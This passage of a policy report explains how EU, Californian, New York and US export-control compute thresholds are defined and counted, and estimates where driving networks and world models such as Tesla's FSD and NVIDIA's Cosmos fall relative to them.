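The divisor is the number of FLOP an H100 performs in an hour at 40% utilisation. Fixing it in advance avoids later arguments about Tesla's real utilisation, but it also makes an answer from the fallback a forecast of compute. If Tesla's utilisation were 20%, a figure based on a statement from Tesla would be twice the fallback figure. Asking for FLOP from the start would therefore be simpler, unless the forecast is for planning a cluster.

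The answer options should be far apart, because an outside estimate can be off by a factor of 10. Choosing correctly between 50,000 and 70,000 H100-hours would be mostly luck. Options such as "under 10,000", "10,000 to 100,000" and "over 100,000" fit the evidence better.

Even if carefully worded, this question would quite likely be annulled, because Tesla hasn't published a new GPU-hour figure since 2019. Questions about published research are more likely to be resolved. A forecaster could ask for the largest training compute reported in any paper on a driving world model by a certain date, since teams such as Valeo's already publish their operation counts.

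## Compute thresholds in law and where driving networks fall

Lawmakers set compute thresholds in operations because a limit in GPU-hours would get looser each time chips got faster. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 10^25 FLOP takes 7 million GPU-hours on H100s and 1.7 million on Rubin chips. Under a limit of 7 million GPU-hours, a developer with Rubin chips could do four times as much training as one with H100s.

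Training compute also combines a network's size and the amount of its training data in one number. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe that number as reasonably easy for developers to estimate. Developers reserve chips well ahead, so they usually know before a run starts whether it will exceed a threshold. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the state's governor, data centre operators may also be able to check the total from outside.

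The table converts the main thresholds to chip-hours, again at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Threshold, FLOP | Use | A100-hours | H100-hours | Rubin-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU, sign of a general-purpose model | 220,000 | 70,000 | 17,000 |
| 10^25 | EU, presumption of systemic risk | 22 million | 7 million | 1.7 million |
| 10^26 | California, and New York from 2027 | 220 million | 70 million | 17 million |

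The EU's lower threshold is 70,000 H100-hours, which happens to be the same number of GPU-hours that Tesla's recruiting page gives for training its 48 networks. Reading Tesla's figure as H100-hours would put the networks exactly at the threshold, but they were well below it.

### The European Union's two lines

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that sell general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech, which meets both criteria because it generates text, but falls outside the rules because it does a single job. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to play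 chess or video games doesn't meet the output criterion.

The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced and carries "systemic risk". Its provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Providers can contest this classification, but the duties apply while the Commission decides.

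These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

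The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation, and France and Germany wanted it higher, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, and *Beyond Training* (2026), from September, gives the threshold as 10^25.

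### What goes into the European total

For the 10^23 threshold, developers count only the operations that contribute directly to updating the parameters. But for the 10^25 threshold, they generally count all the compute that made the model more capable, including fine-tuning and the training of any earlier model whose parameters they started from.

The compute used to generate training data also counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold unless the data is publicly accessible, and so does the compute for samples the developer discarded. For driving networks, this could be the largest part of the total. Valeo's 9-billion-parameter world model needs about 48 teraFLOP for one forward pass over a clip. If generating a clip took 50 passes, a million clips would take 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, more than the 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP of the planned training run.

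Developers don't have to count the compute used for testing, failed experiments, or training reward models, which score a network's outputs during reinforcement learning. They also don't have to count the compute used to train a "parent" model whose skills they pass on to a smaller "student" model. The counted total for one of Waymo's in-car student models could therefore be a small fraction of the compute used to develop it.

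A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. A carmaker adapting a very large model to driving would need more than 2 million H100-hours to reach the higher figure, and most adaptations use far less.

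### The Commission's rules for estimating

Developers can use either the hardware method or the counting method, as long as they believe the result is within 30% of the true total and write down their assumptions. Every operation counts the same, whatever the number format, but operations recomputed in the backward pass don't count. The right utilisation for the hardware method is therefore MFU. The guidelines call it "GPU utilisation", which is easy to confuse with the much higher figure shown in monitoring software.

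One of the European Commission's worked examples is an image generator trained for 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s. The Commission rounds the peak speed to 300 teraFLOP/s and assumes 50% utilisation, which gives just over 10^23 FLOP. At 25% utilisation, the average for NVIDIA's own jobs on H100s, the total would be 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, well under the threshold that the Commission uses the example to help justify.

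The guidelines also seem to contain a mistake that matters for video. They allow the shortcut of six operations per parameter per token for "large" transformers, where attention adds little computation. A footnote defines a transformer as large if it has well over a twelfth as many parameters as its input has tokens. In the seven-camera example, which has 10,080 tokens, that means well over 840 parameters, and every modern network has that many. The footnote should almost certainly refer to the network's width instead of its number of parameters. Attention in this example could more than double the shortcut's result, which is far outside the 30% margin.

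### California, New York and the 2023 order

California's law covers far fewer models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. Developers have to publish a report when they release a frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

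The Californian total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, a margin of error or a method of estimation. A carmaker that fine-tuned another company's frontier model would probably not become a frontier developer, because the law defines one as a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power to train the model.

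New York's RAISE Act sets the same 10^26 threshold and also counts later training together with the original run, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Summaries of the version she signed in December 2025 are out of date. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

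No federal statute overrides these state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported at the end of November that attempts to do so had so far consisted of an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, and that the leading bill was still in Congress.

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked. The order required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report any single cluster with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations a second, if fast enough connections linked its machines. Tesla's Cortex, with 81,000 H100-equivalents in late 2025, would have reached 0.8 × 10^20 by 16-bit peaks and 1.6 ×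 10^20 by 8-bit peaks. Tesla's training runs were far below the threshold for models, but its cluster might have exceeded the threshold for hardware, depending on the number format.

### A score for chips

US export rules limit the chips themselves. The government gives each chip a score called Total Processing Performance, or TPP, which the Compute Law Blog defines as twice the number of multiply-adds per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. Since a multiply-add counts as two operations, this is the dense peak rate in teraFLOP/s times the number of bits:

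A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992

H100: 990 × 16 = 15,840

If a chip's score differs between number formats, the highest score counts. The H100 scores practically the same in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, because its rate doubles when the bit length halves. Rubin scores 64,000 in BF16 but 140,000 in FP8 or FP4.

Unlike TPP, the training thresholds do not weight operations by precision. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 146 days in BF16 or 73 days in FP8, although their TPP is the same in both cases. A GPU-hour in FP8 can therefore count twice as much towards a training threshold as one in BF16.

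#### Chips designed to fit the rules

The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips with both a score of at least 4,800 and a fast connection to other chips. The A100 slightly exceeded both thresholds. NVIDIA responded with the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed as the A100 but a slower connection, and later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. An A800-hour therefore provides the same peak arithmetic as an A100-hour, although runs on many A800s may reach lower utilisation.

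The US government closed this route a year later. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old criteria with simpler ones. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to subject a chip to controls, and lower limits, down to 1,600, applied to chips with a high score relative to their silicon area. IFP describes the H100 and H200 as almost ten times over the threshold, which fits the 1,600 limit; their score is 3.3 times the 4,800 limit.

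NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had a 16-bit peak of 148 teraFLOP/s, which gave it a score of 2,368, just below 2,400, another of the new limits. It had more memory than the H100 but 15% of its arithmetic speed. At 40% utilisation, 10^23 FLOP takes about 470,000 H20-hours, compared with 70,000 H100-hours. A Chinese driving developer using H20s could therefore report far more GPU-hours than a developer using H100s for the same amount of compute.

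The RTX 4090 scores 5,280 when rated by the faster of its two 16-bit rates. That is higher than the A100's score, but training normally uses the slower rate, which is about half the A100's. NVIDIA made a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which has 11% fewer cores and scores about 4,700.

In January 2026 the US government loosened its rules on exporting chips to China. The new rule allows case-by-case licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Federal Register, 2026). AMD's MI325X falls just within these limits, with a TPP of 20,800 in Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*, but the B200, at 36,000, does not. The chip must also be readily available in the United States, which effectively rules out new chips made only for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU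 export rules to China*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a push from both parties for Congress to tighten the rules again in the year-end defence bill.

### Where driving networks fall

The table compares the earlier estimates with the legal thresholds. It also includes Cosmos, a family of video world models for robots and vehicles, which NVIDIA said it trained on 10,000 H100s over three months.

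| Training effort | Training compute, FLOP | Relative to 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| Naumann and colleagues, smaller network on all the data | 2.5 × 10^19 | 1/4,000 |
| Baniodeh and colleagues, largest motion model | 1.9 × 10^20 | 1/500 |
| Yang and colleagues, older design, first stage | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1/70 |
| Besnier and colleagues, planned run | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1/70 |
| Tesla, 48 networks in 2019 | 4 × 10^20 to 1.3 × 10^22 | 1/250 to 1/8 |
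| Wayve, GAIA-1 | 4 × 10^21 to 2 × 10^22 | 1/25 to 1/5 |
| Tesla, driving model of FSD v15 | 1.8 × 10^22 to 1.8 × 10^23 | 1/6 to 1.8 times |
| NVIDIA, all the first Cosmos models | Up to 3 × 10^25 | Up to 300 times |

Only the last two rows reach 10^23. Tesla's driving model could exceed it, depending on the number of training tokens, but it fails the Commission's other criterion because it outputs driving actions. A model like Alpamayo-R1 does generate language, since it writes out its reasoning. If driving is all it can do well, though, it is too narrow, like the speech transcriber in the guidelines. A world model that turns text into driving video is harder to classify, because the Commission treats text-to-video models as capable of many tasks. One that can only generate street scenes would probably still be too narrow.

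Cosmos comes near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Three months on 10,000 H100s is at most 21.6 million GPU-hours, or 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP at 25% utilisation and 3.1 × 10^25 at 40%. But the threshold applies to each model separately, and NVIDIA trained several in that time. If the largest took a third of the hours, its total would be between 6 × 10^24 and 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, probably just under the threshold. A larger share of the hours, or compute used to generate training data, could put it over. Cosmos is much more likely than a driving network to count as general-purpose, because it was built for many kinds of machines.

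Tesla has enough hardware to reach the thresholds. If all 230,000 H100-equivalents in its two Texas clusters were running, they could do 10^25 FLOP in about two days at 25% utilisation and 10^26 in about three weeks. But to use 10^25 FLOP, a 3-billion-parameter model would have to train on 5.6 × 10^14 tokens, or more than 8 million hours of driving at the token rate assumed for FSD v15. Driving networks improve slowly with more data, so Tesla has little reason to train on that much. Even if Tesla's training compute grew 4.17 times a year, as fast as that of the largest AI models, its driving model would take roughly three to four and a half years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

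### Vehicle law applies at any size

A driving system trained with little compute is still subject to regulation. Training the smaller of Naumann's networks took 1/400,000 of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but a mistake by a network like it could still kill someone if a company used it to drive on public roads.

In the EU, an authority has to approve a type of car before the maker can sell it. The AI Act mostly does not govern this approval. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that motor vehicles are among the products for which the Act relies on sector legislation to introduce AI requirements. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall of unsafe vehicles. California also requires permits for driverless cars. These rules concern how the vehicle behaves,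 so a developer can't avoid them by training a smaller network.

Both kinds of law can apply to one car. If a carmaker sells a car in the EU with a general-purpose model built in, the model's developer still has the legal duties that apply to the model, and the carmaker still needs approval for the vehicle.

### The argument over compute thresholds

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in 2024. As *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) summarises it, compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities and risks and is easier to measure than a model's other inputs, so regulators can use it as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the burden on industry is low, since only a few companies can do the largest training runs and each does one or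 two a year.

Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argued that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to justify a fixed threshold. Small models now often outperform much larger ones from a few years earlier because of better data and methods. A threshold can therefore exclude a dangerous small model and cover a harmless large one.

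Driving supports Hooker on one point. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that one weakness of compute as a measure is that different kinds of model use vastly different amounts of it. For example, 10^22 FLOP is a lot for a driving network but very little for a chatbot, so no single number can identify the most advanced models in both fields. This matters little for the EU and state laws, which target general-purpose models, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to extend a threshold to driving.

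The report reaches a conclusion close to Heim and Koessler's. Its experts advise against using compute alone and think it may work best as an initial screen that takes little effort. They also mention the shift of computing from training to inference, where more computation on each question produces better answers. *Beyond Training* lists this shift as one of four ways to build a highly capable model below the threshold, along with fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones and expanding a trained model. It found no threshold regime that attaches duties to inference. A driving network can't gain much from longer inference because a car has only a fraction of a second to react. Reusing parts of other models is much more relevant, since many driving networks already start from a language or video model.

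Fixed thresholds also cover more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months. Regulators would then have many models to examine. Raising the threshold would help for a while, and California has planned for this by having its technology department recommend changes to the definitions every year (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

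### Estimates near a legal line

An outside estimate of training compute can easily be off by a factor of three to ten. An error that size hardly matters for Waymo's motion model, which would need 500 times more compute to reach even 10^23, but it can change whether a model near a threshold appears to be over it. The table gives the chance that a model is over a threshold when the best estimate is below it. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and uses Epoch AI's "Confident" band (a factor of 3) and "Likely" band (a factor of 10).

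| Best estimate | Chance of being over, factor of 3 | Chance of being over, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the threshold | 15% | 31% |
| A fifth of the threshold | 1% | 13% |
| A tenth of the threshold | Under 0.1% | 5% |

The central assumption of 3 × 10^12 tokens gives a training compute of 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP for FSD v15. With an uncertainty of a factor of 3, the chance that the driving model's training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP is a little under one in five.

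It is often unclear whether a model's training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, when the Commission's guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that might be, so more than a third of the candidates were uncertain.

Developers have their own records, so their estimates should be much better, but the 30% margin is narrow. A guessed utilisation is not accurate enough, since 25% and 40% give totals that differ by a factor of 1.6. Counting each multiply-add as one operation would turn a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP into a reported 8 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold. Even an estimate within the margin can fall on the wrong side of the threshold, because the true total could be above 10^25 whenever the reported total is above about 7.7 × 10^24. A developer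 in that range would be wise to measure its utilisation, count the operations separately and talk to the Commission before training starts.
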